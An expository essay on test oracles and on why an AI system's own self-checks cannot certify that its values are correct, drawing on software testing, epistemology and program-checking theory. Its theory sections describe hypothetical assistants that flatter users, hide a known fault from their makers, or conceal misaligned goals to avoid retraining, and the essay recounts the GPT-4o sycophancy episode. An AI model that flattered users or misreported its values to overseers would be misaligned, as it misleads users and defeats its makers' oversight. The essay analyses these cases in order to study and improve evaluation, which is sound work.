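# Why a system's own diagnostics cannot certify that its values are correct

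## What a test needs in order to tell right from wrong

Self-checking means using a system to judge its own work. Programmers have relied on it for decades, and AI developers now routinely ask a model to rate its own behaviour, look for faults in an answer it has just given, or audit another model built the same way. These checks are easy to run and catch many mistakes. They are less reliable when the doubt concerns the system's values, or objective, meaning what its choices actually promote rather than what its makers intended, because whatever corrupted the objective may also have corrupted the judging. Software testers faced a simpler form of this problem long before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

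*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses as its running example a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. If a programmer implements only the divisible-by-4 rule, the function answers "yes" for 1900. The run doesn't reveal the error, because the program finishes and the output has the right form. To detect it, the tester has to know from another source that 1900 was not a leap year.

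That "somewhere else" is the test oracle, the source a tester relies on to judge whether an observed behaviour is correct, such as a specification, a reference program, a rule or a person. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a trustworthy one for a given system. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, formally defines an oracle as a partial function *D* from a sequence of test activities (inputs given, responses observed) to true or false. "Partial" means that *D* gives no verdict on some behaviours. The survey also defines an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which covers every case and is always right. Outside trivial cases nobody has *G*, so testers work with some *D* and hope that it agrees with *G* where it matters.

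### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by source into specified, derived, implicit and human. An oracle of any of these kinds can miss the fault in the leap-year function.

A specified oracle relies on a statement of what the program should do. One common form is the assertion, a condition that the program checks as it runs. Mughal and Bilal give the example that any year reported as a leap year must be divisible by 4. This assertion would catch a function that reported 2023 as a leap year, but it would miss the same error for 1900, which is divisible by 4 but was not a leap year. A complete specification would catch both errors, but most testers in industry do not have one.

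Derived oracles come from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Regression testing, for instance, compares a new version with the old one and treats any unplanned difference as a fault. If both versions have the century error, their outputs match and the test passes.

An implicit oracle uses general knowledge of what is nearly always wrong, usually illustrated by a crash. A tester can recognise a crash without knowing anything about calendars, so the method works on almost any program, but for the same reason it can't detect that a program has wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. The remaining option is a human oracle, a person who looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. Someone who knows the full leap year rule will notice the error, but someone who learned at school that every fourth year is a leap year will not.

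Whether a test's verdict is good depends on what it rests on. Mughal and Bilal call this the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. They add a source that was not needed in the older survey, a language model's own knowledge with no outside reference. Of the 83 studies they reviewed, 17 relied chiefly on this source, and they warn that such an oracle "can be wrong with no signal that it is". Another 17 took the existing code or its existing tests as the authority, which catches later changes but misses any bug already present. Researchers planted faults in only 13 of the 83 studies to find out whether the oracle would detect them.

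There is some evidence that tests catch fewer faults when they take their standard from the thing being tested. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites work by Konstantinou and colleagues in which test oracles written by language models tended to capture what a program did rather than what it was meant to do. In a follow-up on small functions, tests that a model generated from faulty code still caught about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

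### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

The leap-year case is easy to check because anyone can look up the rule. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs whose outputs nobody can check this way, and called them "non-testable". Her central case, which Barr and colleagues quote, is the program "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, engineers can simulate how a new bridge will bear a storm as often as they like, but they have no list of correct outputs to compare with the results.

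The term "non-testable" is slightly misleading, because the obstacle lies in applying an oracle. Patel and Hierons (2018) note in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* that researchers use the term interchangeably with "oracle problem". Testers have partial remedies. One is metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold between several outputs of one program. Another is the pseudo-oracle, which Weyuker and her colleague Davis proposed. It is a second program that another team writes independently for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but they may also agree because both contain the same mistake. How often that happens is an empirical question.

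### Meeting the specification and wanting the right thing

Suppose the programmer of the leap-year function was following a written specification that read "report every year divisible by 4". The function then does exactly what the specification requires. An oracle built from that specification will accept "yes" for 1900 and reject a corrected function that answers "no".

Engineers distinguish verification from validation for this reason. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines verification as establishing that a product complies with its requirements, and validation as establishing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces Barry Boehm's 1984 version, which is easier to remember. An engineer doing verification asks "am I building the product right?"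 and one doing validation asks "am I building the right product?"

Verification takes the specification as given, so it cannot show that the specification is wrong. Validation needs some access to what people wanted, so NASA has typical users try the product under realistic conditions. Whether a system's values are correct is a question of validation, but a system that compares its conduct with its own working standard is doing verification at best.

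### Language models and the checks they perform

A language model is a program that produces text, and its developers train it rather than write its behaviour line by line. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training for the models behind ChatGPT. The developers first train the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training process rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

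Nobody writes down the objective that training produces. Developers choose the training signals, and training strengthens whatever tendencies earn high ratings. Often, several different tendencies would have earned the same ratings. For example, when the truth is welcome, a model that informs people and a model that pleases them are rated equally, so developers cannot tell from those ratings which one they have. An objective is misaligned if it differs from the one that developers or users intended.

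Developers use models as checkers in several ways. In self-evaluation, a model rates or describes its own behaviour or aims. In self-critique, it searches for faults in its own answer. A judge model is a language model that scores outputs or transcripts, either its own or another model's. A model-graded audit is a whole safety assessment in which models conduct or score the tests. As Mughal and Bilal point out, "LLM-as-a-judge" names only the mechanism that produces a verdict. The term covers judges that apply a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what they absorbed in training.

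Outside oracles are hard to find for these systems, especially for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software tools. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call the oracle problem "especially acute" for agents. A tester cannot simply compare an agent's output with a stored answer, because the same request can have many acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable may depend on the context or on who is asking. A product manager and a technical lead, for example, may need different answers to the same question. Many failures also show only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations, so a correct-looking final answer is weaker evidence that the agent worked properly than it would be for a calculator.

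Even when a benchmark has an automatic scorer, somebody has to check the scorer. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined a widely used benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks. Its scoring function compares the database as the agent left it with the database that a reference solution would produce. To compute the second, it resets the database, runs the reference solution there, and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which uses only the first result and doesn't read the database again. But Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself. The error involved no misaligned objective, but it meant that an agent that did nothing except say goodbye could pass the database check. When Chen replayed 4,320 recorded runs against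 a clean database, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and the agent with the highest score dropped to third of four. All 1,244 verdicts that changed went from pass to fail.

### An assistant that has learned to please

Suppose developers want an assistant to inform users, but they rely heavily on user ratings to train it, and it learns to choose whichever answer the user will like best. It also scores answers, including its own, by how much they would please the user. A user shows it a retirement plan that counts the same pension twice, says they are greatly relieved to have the matter settled, and asks whether the plan works. The assistant replies that it does.

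The assistant's makers start with self-evaluation and ask it to rate the quality of its reply. It gives nine out of ten, which is an honest rating of how delighted the user would be. For self-critique, it reports that the reply was a little brisk and failed to congratulate the user on years of careful saving. It then writes a warmer version, which scores higher but is no more accurate. Finally, the makers test for consistency by rewording the question several times. The assistant gives the same reassurance each time because that is still the answer that pleases the user.

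Suppose a team tests a model that favors agreeable answers by bringing in a judge model from the same lineage, meaning one with the same base weights, training data and training procedure. The judge probably favors such answers too and gives high marks, so the two models' errors are correlated and the second opinion adds less than it seems to. User ratings are also high, which is almost inevitable because ratings of that kind produced the tendency.

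A quiz with an answer key is a fair test of an assistant's knowledge, and the key is independent of the assistant. But the quiz can't show whether the assistant aims to inform people or to please them, because its questions are ones where the correct answer is also the pleasing one. People who ask for the capital of Australia, for example, are pleased to be told the right city, so an assistant that aims to please will do well.

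A person who added up the pensions would expose the fault in a minute, as would an answer key made up of questions whose true answers are unwelcome. The assistant might even have exposed it if the user had written "I suspect a mistake in here, please find it", because finding the mistake would then have pleased the user. The assistant can do the arithmetic, but its standard for a good answer is wrong, so every check that used the same standard failed too.

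In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later acknowledged that this signal can favour agreeable responses. Before release, the model did generally well on the company's regular test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. It began withdrawing it within days.

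OpenAI had a suitable specification, a published document that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. User approval was part of both the training signal and the test, and people with a different standard noticed a problem that the metrics had not shown. OpenAI does not report that GPT-4o graded itself, so the case is not evidence about models grading themselves.

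### Detecting and certifying

To detect is to find a fault that is there. To certify is to justify confidence that none is there. Testers usually want both from the same test. Barr and colleagues speak of inputs that reveal faults if any are present and "give confidence in their absence" if none turn up. The two aims make different demands on the oracle, and the survey's own definitions bring this out. An oracle is *sound* if whatever it accepts is truly correct:

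*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)

It is *complete* if it accepts whatever is truly correct:

*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)

If an oracle is complete, anything it rejects is wrong. Detection relies on this property. The oracle must also reject some faults, since one that accepted everything would be complete but useless. But it can miss many faults and still be useful, and when it raises a false alarm, someone can investigate and dismiss it. Crash detection works this way. A crash is almost always incorrect behaviour, but the absence of a crash is little evidence that the behaviour is correct.

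Certification requires more than a sound oracle. Even a perfectly sound oracle can assess only the behaviours that someone tested, so a finite set of trials has to represent all the others. NASA's *Product Verification* accordingly reserves the word "certification" for an audit in which engineers present all the evidence to an authority that decides whether a design may fly.

An assistant that aims to please can still detect errors. If it reports an arithmetical error in an answer, its makers can check the sum, so the report is useful whatever the assistant's motives. But if it rates an answer nine out of ten, the rating doesn't certify that the answer is right, because the assistant would have given the same rating to a wrong answer that pleased the user.

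## Theory: why a system's clean report about its own values proves little

The assistant that rated its pension answer nine out of ten applied its standard correctly, but the standard was wrong. The same can happen to any agent that scores its own conduct. In the argument below, *U* is the objective that people wanted an agent to pursue, and *U*′ is the objective it does pursue. An objective is a rule that gives every possible act a score.

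1. The agent chooses whichever available act scores highest on *U*′.
2. People wanted the act that scores highest on *U*. The agent's values are wrong, in a way that matters, if *U* and *U*′ sometimes favour different acts.
3. To check its values, the agent needs a standard to score its conduct against. It always has *U*′. It may also have learned what *U* is, much as a salesman can know perfectly well which product would suit the customer best.
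4. If the agent scores its conduct by *U*′, it passes, because by step 1 it chose the acts that score highest on *U*′. This holds whatever *U*′ happens to be.
5. If the agent scores its conduct by *U*, it can find the acts on which the two objectives disagree. But reporting them is a further act, so by step 1 the agent reports them only if doing so scores highest on *U*′.
6. A clean report is therefore to be expected from an agent whose values are right, from one that checked itself by *U*′, and from one that found the gap and had a reason to hide it. Someone who has only the report cannot tell which of these agents wrote it.

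Step 1 is an idealisation. Language models do not compute a single score for every act, and how a model describes itself may come from different training than how it treats users. This matters at step 5, because such a model could pursue the wrong thing and still say so when asked. A strict maximiser of *U*′ would admit this only if doing so scored highest under *U*′.

### Three ways a faulty system can answer

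The pleasing assistant, as described so far, has no standard except *U*′. Its clean report involves no deception, and asking it to check more carefully only makes it apply *U*′ more carefully. A system that had learned to aim for the shortest possible answers would also pass its own inspection, because it would check only whether its answers were short.

Now suppose the assistant still aims to please users but has also learned what people mean by honest advice, and it reports truthfully to its makers. They ask whether it left out anything the user needed to know. It replies that the plan counts one pension twice and that it kept quiet because the user seemed relieved. The self-check works in this case, and it may be the easiest way to find the fault. It works only if the agent understands *U* well enough to see how *U*′ differs from it, and if *U*′ does not control the agent's reports.

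An assistant can also understand *U* and still shape its report to suit *U*′. It notices the pension error, knows that its makers would call its silence a fault, and tells them what they hope to hear. It need not be plotting against its makers, who are just another audience to please. A system with longer-term aims might also hide the gap between *U* and *U*′ because admitting it could lead its makers to retrain it, after which it would stop pursuing *U*′.

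Teaching a system more about human values therefore has an uncertain effect on its self-reports. A system that understands *U* can expose a fault it would otherwise have missed, and it can also write a more convincing clean report.

### What a clean report is worth in numbers

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. It multiplies the odds that one held before seeing the evidence by a ratio:

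odds after = odds before × (chance of a clean report if the values are right ÷ chance of a clean report if they are wrong)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 systems have the right values, so a system picked at random has a 90% chance of being good. Good systems give a clean report 99% of the time and a false alarm the other 1%, while bad systems give a clean report 97% of the time. The clean reports then come from 891 good systems and 97 bad ones. A system with a clean report therefore has an 891 in 988 chance of being good, or about 90.2%, which is only 0.2 percentage points higher than before the report.

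Change one number. If bad systems admit the fault 90% of the time, only 10 of them give clean reports, and 891 out of 901 is about 98.9%. The wording of the report is the same as before, and so are the good systems and the starting estimate. Only the admission rate of bad systems differs:

| Bad systems that admit the fault | Chance the values are right after a clean report | Chance the values are wrong after an admission |
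|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.9% | 0% |
| 3% | 90.2% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 84.7% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 90.9% |

If bad systems never admit anything, a clean report even lowers the estimate slightly, because only good systems ever raise an alarm.

A system's report on its own values cannot show how often systems with bad values admit to having them. Asking the system whether it would disclose bad values does not help, because a system that hides its faults would also say yes. Estimating the admission rate requires systems already known to have bad values, so researchers deliberately give models bad objectives and count how many admit it.

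Repeating the question does not help much either. In the original example, each clean report multiplies the odds by about 1.02, so ten independent reports would raise the probability from 90% to about 91.7%. But the same objective produces all ten reports, so they are not independent and the true gain is smaller.

An admission of a fault can be stronger evidence than a clean report. Even in the original example, where bad systems almost never admit a fault, the admissions come from 3 bad systems and 9 good ones, which raises the chance of wrong values from 10% to 25%. False alarms limit how much an admission proves. Developers who train a model to sound humble may get one that admits to faults it doesn't have, and if good and bad systems admit faults equally often, an admission carries no information. But an admission usually names something specific that a person can check, such as the pension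 sum, which a clean report does not.

### Asking a source about itself

Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed. Thomas Reid wrote in the eighteenth century that if people doubted a man's honesty, it would be ridiculous to settle the matter by asking him. Ludwig Wittgenstein gives a similar example in section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true.

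Wittgenstein was discussing a person who invents a sign for a sensation nobody else could know about, and who later checks the use of the sign against a memory of what it meant. Nothing exists apart from the memory for it to be right or wrong about, so it confirms itself. In Wittgenstein's words, "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns against reading this as a worry about forgetfulness. An agent that checks its conduct by *U*′ is in a different position because there is a fact about what people wanted, so its verdict can be false. The newspaper is a closer comparison, because the events it reports either happened or did not, and a second copy from the same press cannot help establish which.

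Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named the general problem. He asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect a track record by listing many beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, and counting how many were true. But checking those beliefs also requires the senses. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston has to look out of the window, look at a photograph, or read an instrument to find out whether you are right. The argument is circular because he has to rely on perception to accept its premises. Unlike in the familiar kind of circular argument, the conclusion that perception is reliable is not itself a premise.

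Alston argues that a track record can justify believing that perception is reliable, provided that perception is in fact reliable and that people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that their eyes work. But the record can't rationally persuade someone who doubts the conclusion, because that person will doubt the premises too. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he concedes that the same is true of gazing into a crystal ball: if the method is reliable, its own record will show that it is. By the same reasoning, an agent with the right values might be justified in trusting its self-check, but that would not help its makers, who ran the check because they were in doubt.

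Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne shows how a self-checked track record can look like evidence. Roxanne trusts the fuel gauge in her car without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A model does the same thing if it scores a hundred of its own answers by its own standard and concludes from the high marks that the standard is good.

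It is hard to say which rule Roxanne breaks. Stewart Cohen argued that any theory of knowledge has a problem if it lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know that the source is reliable, because they can then learn too easily that it is reliable. Yet if people had to establish the reliability of every source first, they could never start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution. An engineer doesn't need to solve this general problem to test a gauge. Perception as a whole has no outside check, but Roxanne could pour a measured can of fuel into an empty tank and see whether the gauge shows the right amount.

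Barnett (2013), in *What’s the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, separates bootstrapping from simply asking a source whether it is reliable. Roxanne's procedure cannot fail, since she counts every reading in the gauge's favour. A direct question can fail, because the source might say no, so a yes may carry some information. He works out how much, for an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. A visitor thinks that any given islander is equally likely to be either. If islander A says that islander B is a knight, the visitor should be 3/4 confident that B is one. If A says that A is a knight, the figure is only 2/3. A knight will always say so and a fool will say so half the time, which gives

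½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔

The figure is lower because whenever a fool is wrong about himself, he falsely claims to be a knight. A "no" would show that the speaker is not a knight, since no knight would give that answer.

So far this supports some trust in self-reports. But Barnett then adds knaves, who always answer incorrectly, to the island and makes the three types equally likely. Knaves claim to be knights as reliably as knights do. When an islander claims to be a knight, the visitor should think knight 40% likely, knave 40% and fool 20%, and should still expect any other answer from this islander to be right only half the time. When asked about its own values, a system that shapes its reports to suit *U*′ behaves like the knave.

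Some philosophers build this thought into the definition of knowledge. On their view, people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A guru's followers fail this condition when they rely on his own assurance that he is reliable, because he would give it either way. The condition has well-known problems as a definition, since it rules out some ordinary knowledge gained by generalising from past cases. The Bayesian ratio keeps the useful part but makes it a matter of degree. It measures how much less likely a clean report is if the system's values are wrong than if they are right.

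### What Gödel's theorem adds

Discussions of self-checking often cite Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem applies to formal theories, meaning sets of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, that are strong enough to do basic arithmetic. Such a theory can express the claim that no contradiction follows from its own axioms, but if the theory is consistent, it cannot prove that claim.

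The older, simpler fact that anything follows from a contradiction matters more here. It means that an inconsistent theory proves every statement it can express, including its own consistency. Even if Gödel had been wrong and sound theories could prove their own consistency, such a proof would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent theory would have one too. In the terms of the Bayesian example, inconsistent theories give a clean report 100% of the time. Gödel's theorem makes such a proof alarming, because only inconsistent theories of this kind can have one.

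Gödel's theorem does not show that an AI system's values are uncheckable, because a language model is not a formal theory and its remarks about itself are not theorems. Consistency is also a much weaker property than correctness. Suppose ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and add the false axiom that it is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is still consistent, yet it proves false statements, including that it is itself inconsistent.

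### What a system can find from inside

Even if the argument in numbered steps is right, a system can still find some errors in its objective by reflection. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if human vision were unreliable at random, it would produce many conflicting beliefs and people would notice. Similarly, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can discover the conflict without knowing what anyone wanted, which is the principle behind consistency tests. But people would not notice systematic errors in vision this way, because the resulting beliefs would agree with each other. The pleasing assistant gave the same reassurance however its makers worded the question, so its objective is fully consistent and these tests would not detect that it is wrong.

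A more general objection is that people also have to judge their values with their own minds, and few conclude that self-examination is worthless. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that nobody can step outside their own mind to inspect it, but argues that people should still inspect it as well as they can. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and then gives a mass for the helium atom. Nothing about the sheet explains how that figure could have come to match real helium. Natural selection at least begins to explain how a brain's beliefs could come to match reality, because it would have removed brains that reasoned too badly.

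Yudkowsky also describes how people correct large errors from inside a belief system. People who give up a religion notice, while they still believe, that prayers go unanswered or that the creation story does not make sense even on its own premises. They don't first enter a neutral state and assess the religion from there.

This rules out the strongest version of the argument, in which a mind could never discover that its own standards were wrong. Still, his examples mostly concern beliefs, and false beliefs tend to produce failed predictions, while a wrong objective need not. The assistant can predict very accurately what will please people, and nothing in its experience will contradict its wish to please them. It has a reason to change only if it also cares about something its flattery damages, such as the user's finances. If it cares only about *U*′, it can learn that people wanted *U*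 without gaining any reason to pursue *U*.

Asking where a standard came from is more promising. If developers rewarded the assistant for user approval, that history is a reason to suspect it of flattery. The assistant could infer this as well as anyone, but the evidence would be the training record, which people can read for themselves.

Humans cannot certify their own values by introspection either, and the makers of an AI system may well be mistaken about what is good. But the makers are asking only whether the system pursues what they wanted, and they have evidence about this that did not pass through *U*′.

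### A test that starts from the human's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show that under strong assumptions a short test can establish that a robot's values are right. The robot moves through a simulated environment made up of states, and a reward function gives each state a score. The human's reward function is *R* and the robot's is *R*′, and they play the parts of *U* and *U*′. For each state *s*, let *B*(*s*) be the most reward that any agent could expect to collect from there, and let *P*(*s*) be what the robot would collect, with later rewards counting for less. Both use the human's scoring. The robot is aligned to within ε if

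*B*(*s*) − *P*(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*

and exactly aligned if ε is zero.

The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally under *R*′ and that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. In one example, set on an island on a grid, the human's weights are 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each blue square of water. The robot has its own weights, *w*′, for the same three colours.

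To build the test, Brown and colleagues take each state and pair an action that is best by the human's weights with one that is not. For each of the two actions they work out how much of every feature the agent would go on to meet if it followed the human's optimal policy afterwards. Subtracting one list from the other gives a row of numbers, and the rows together form a matrix, Δ. Multiplying a row by a set of weights shows how much better the human's preferred action is according to those weights. The robot passes if every result is positive:

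Δ*w*′ > 0

A robot that passes the test will act optimally by the human's standard. In test-oracle terms, the test is sound but not complete, because a robot can fail it without doing anything the human would mind. This can happen when the human considers two actions equally good and the robot strongly prefers one of them. The test can also be very short, and on the island two questions are enough. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the other checks that it would rather cross white squares than enter the water.

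The human's values enter when someone decides which action in each pair is better. If the robot built Δ itself and used *R*′ to make that decision, each row multiplied by *w*′ would give the margin by which the robot prefers one action to the other. That margin is always positive, so the robot would pass whatever its weights were. This is step 4 of the argument in matrix form.

The guarantee also assumes that the tester gets accurate answers about the robot. The theorem covers testers who can query the robot's weights, its reward at particular states, its estimates of long-run reward, or its preferences between possible courses of action. A robot that knew the human's weights could pass by reporting them as its own. So the result applies when a tester can read the robot's real objective, and it gives no reason to trust the robot's own statement of that objective.

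Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment if the tester can only watch what the robot does. A robot that picks its moves at random might happen to choose well every time. If it had four directions to choose from and only one was right each time, it would get through ten observations about once in a million attempts. That is rare, but because it can happen, the observations can't prove that the robot is aligned. In practice a tester might accept that risk, and the same work includes approximate tests that allow for it.

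People cannot write their values down as a list of weights, so Brown and colleagues inferred the human's reward function for a simulated driving task from choices between pairs of trajectories. When a program with a known reward function stood in for the human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot using real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. Any error in the inferred reward function carries over into Δ, so a robot with the same error would pass the test.

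## Theory: what programs can check about themselves

The test for the robot on the island came with a proof, but the tester had to supply the human's values. Computer scientists have proved similar guarantees for checks on ordinary programs, and some of these checks even query the program being checked.

Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, define a program checker, which judges a single output of another program. Suppose a program *P* should compute a function *f*, and someone has run it on an input *x*. The checker looks at *P*(*x*) and may run *P* on other inputs as well. It has to meet two requirements, each with a chance of error that the user can make as small as they like:

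- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts.
- If *P*(*x*) is wrong, the checker rejects.

If *P*(*x*) is right but *P* fails on some other input, the checker may give either verdict. The guarantee therefore covers only the answer *P*(*x*), not the whole program. Not counting the time *P* takes, the checker must also be faster than any program that computes *f*. This rules out writing a second program for *f* and comparing the answers, a method that could miss a mistake both programs share.

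### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the school method takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the result, or *n*³ in all. Suppose a program reports that the product of *A* and *B* is *C*. In the late 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check this without redoing the work:

1. Toss a coin for each entry of a column *r* of length *n*, writing 0 or 1.
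2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept if the two columns are equal, and reject if they differ.

If *C* is the product, the columns always agree, so the test never rejects a correct product. Multiplying a matrix by a column takes about *n*² operations, and each round does this three times, as Raskhodnikova (2022) notes in *Randomness in Computing*. For *n* = 1,000 that is about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method.

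For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A faulty program returns (19, 22) and (44, 49), so one entry is too high by 1 and its neighbour is too low by 1. There are four possible columns *r*:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
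| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | reject |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | accept |

In the last row the two errors cancel. Half of the columns expose the fault, and Chen Xiangle (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent*, shows with a short argument that the share can never be lower. Once every coin has been tossed except the one that decides whether a given wrong entry in *C* counts, that last coin either adds the entry's error to the row's total discrepancy or leaves it out. The two possible totals differ by the error, which is not zero, so at most one of them can be zero. A wrong product therefore passes a round with probability at most one half.

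After ten rounds the probability is at most 1 in 1,024. The course notes *CSE525* explain that the halving depends on fresh coin tosses in every round, which make the outcomes independent. Repeated reports from one agent about its own values lack this independence.

The Bayesian calculation in the last section depended on how often a faulty system's report reveals the fault, which cannot be learned from the report itself. For Freivalds' test, a proof establishes a minimum detection rate. If 100 of 1,000 products are wrong, ten rounds miss at most 0.1 of them on average, so a product that passes is right with a probability of about 99.99%. This holds however the errors arose, even if somebody chose them to defeat the test, provided that they did not know *r* in advance. Somebody who knew that *r* would be (1, 1) could have produced the wrong matrix above on purpose.

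Until recently, no one knew how much faster the check could be than the computation. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* becomes very large. OpenAI settled its value at 9/4 on 24 November 2026 in the preprint *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, which would have left Freivalds' test with no advantage in the exponent over the best possible method. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), OpenAI had shown in October that 9/4 is achievable, and the November preprint proved that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) contains a separate, constructive proof of the October result.

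Checking is therefore faster than multiplying, by a factor that grows slowly, like *n*^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the factor is only 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows, so ten rounds of checking would take as long as an ideal multiplication program. The factor is much larger for the multiplication methods people actually use.

Chen Xiangle also proves that this saving in computation depends on randomness. In exact arithmetic with real numbers, a check that uses no randomness and never errs has the same exponent as multiplication. Checking a product with less computation than multiplying therefore requires accepting a small risk of error and making random choices that are not available to the program in advance.

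### Putting questions to the program itself

Freivalds' test never runs the suspect program again, but another checker from Blum and Kannan does. It is for programs that decide whether two networks of points and lines are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose *P* reports that networks *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to pick *G* or *H*, shuffles the labels of the one it picked, and runs *P* on *G* and the shuffled copy.

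If *P* is a correct program, it will answer "isomorphic" for every copy of *G* and "not isomorphic" for every copy of *H*. But if *P* was wrong and the two networks are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of *G* looks exactly like a shuffled copy of *H*. *P* cannot distinguish them, so it gives the expected answer only half the time, and ten rounds again reduce the risk of missing the error to 1 in 1,024.

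If *P* had reported that the networks were isomorphic, the checker would use further runs of *P* to work out a relabelling point by point. It could then compare the two networks line by line without relying on *P*.

So a program can give useful evidence about its own answer even if it is badly broken or built to deceive. This works because the checker made each copy and knows the right answer, while *P* cannot work out which answer the checker expects. But when developers ask a model whether its values are right, usually they do not know the answer and the model can easily guess which one they would like.

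### A program that computes the wrong function consistently

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended this work from single answers to whole programs. Their self-testers use a program's own outputs to find out whether it is right on most inputs. The best-known one is for linear functions, which satisfy

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

for every *x* and *y*. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the program *g* on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks that the first two outputs add up to the third.

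Suppose the program should compute *f*(*x*) = 2*x* modulo 101, a prime number. "Modulo 101" means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts, so 135 becomes 34. By mistake the programmer wrote 3*x*. The tester picks 20 and 45. The program returns 60 for 20 and 34 for 45, which add up to 94. For 65 it returns 195 modulo 101, which is also 94, so it passes. It will pass for every other pair too, because

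3*x* + 3*y* = 3(*x* + *y*)

A million rounds would add nothing. The program is wrong on every input except 0, and it has a perfect record.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that a program which passes the test with high probability must agree with some linear function on most inputs. Modulo 101 there are exactly 101 linear functions, one for each multiplier from 0 to 100. The test can still eliminate programs that are far from all of them, but it cannot identify the multiplier the user wanted. One outside fact is enough for that, since anyone who knows that *f*(1) should be 2 can see that the program wrongly returns 3.

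Checking this anchor only at the input 1 can miss an error. Suppose a program returns 2 for the input 1 and computes 3*x* everywhere else, perhaps because a programmer patched the one case that someone had complained about. The program passes the comparison of *g*(1) with 2, and it fails the linearity test only about 3% of the time, when the test happens to use the patched input. The solution is to pick a random *r* and check that *g*(*r* + 1) − *g*(*r*) is also 2. With *r* = 57, the program returns 73 for 58 and 70 for 57, so the difference is 3 instead of 2.

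The same trick can repair a program that is mostly right. It finds *f*(*x*) by computing *g*(*x* − *r*) + *g*(*r*) for several random values of *r* and taking the most common result. If the program errs on at most one input in eight, each attempt is right at least three-quarters of the time, because it relies on two random inputs. But for the program with the wrong multiplier, this procedure reliably returns 3*x*, even undoing the patch at 1, the only nonzero input where the program was right.

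### Metamorphic testing

Few programs compute linear functions, but many obey some other relation that metamorphic testing can use. A standard example is the sine function, for which

sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*)

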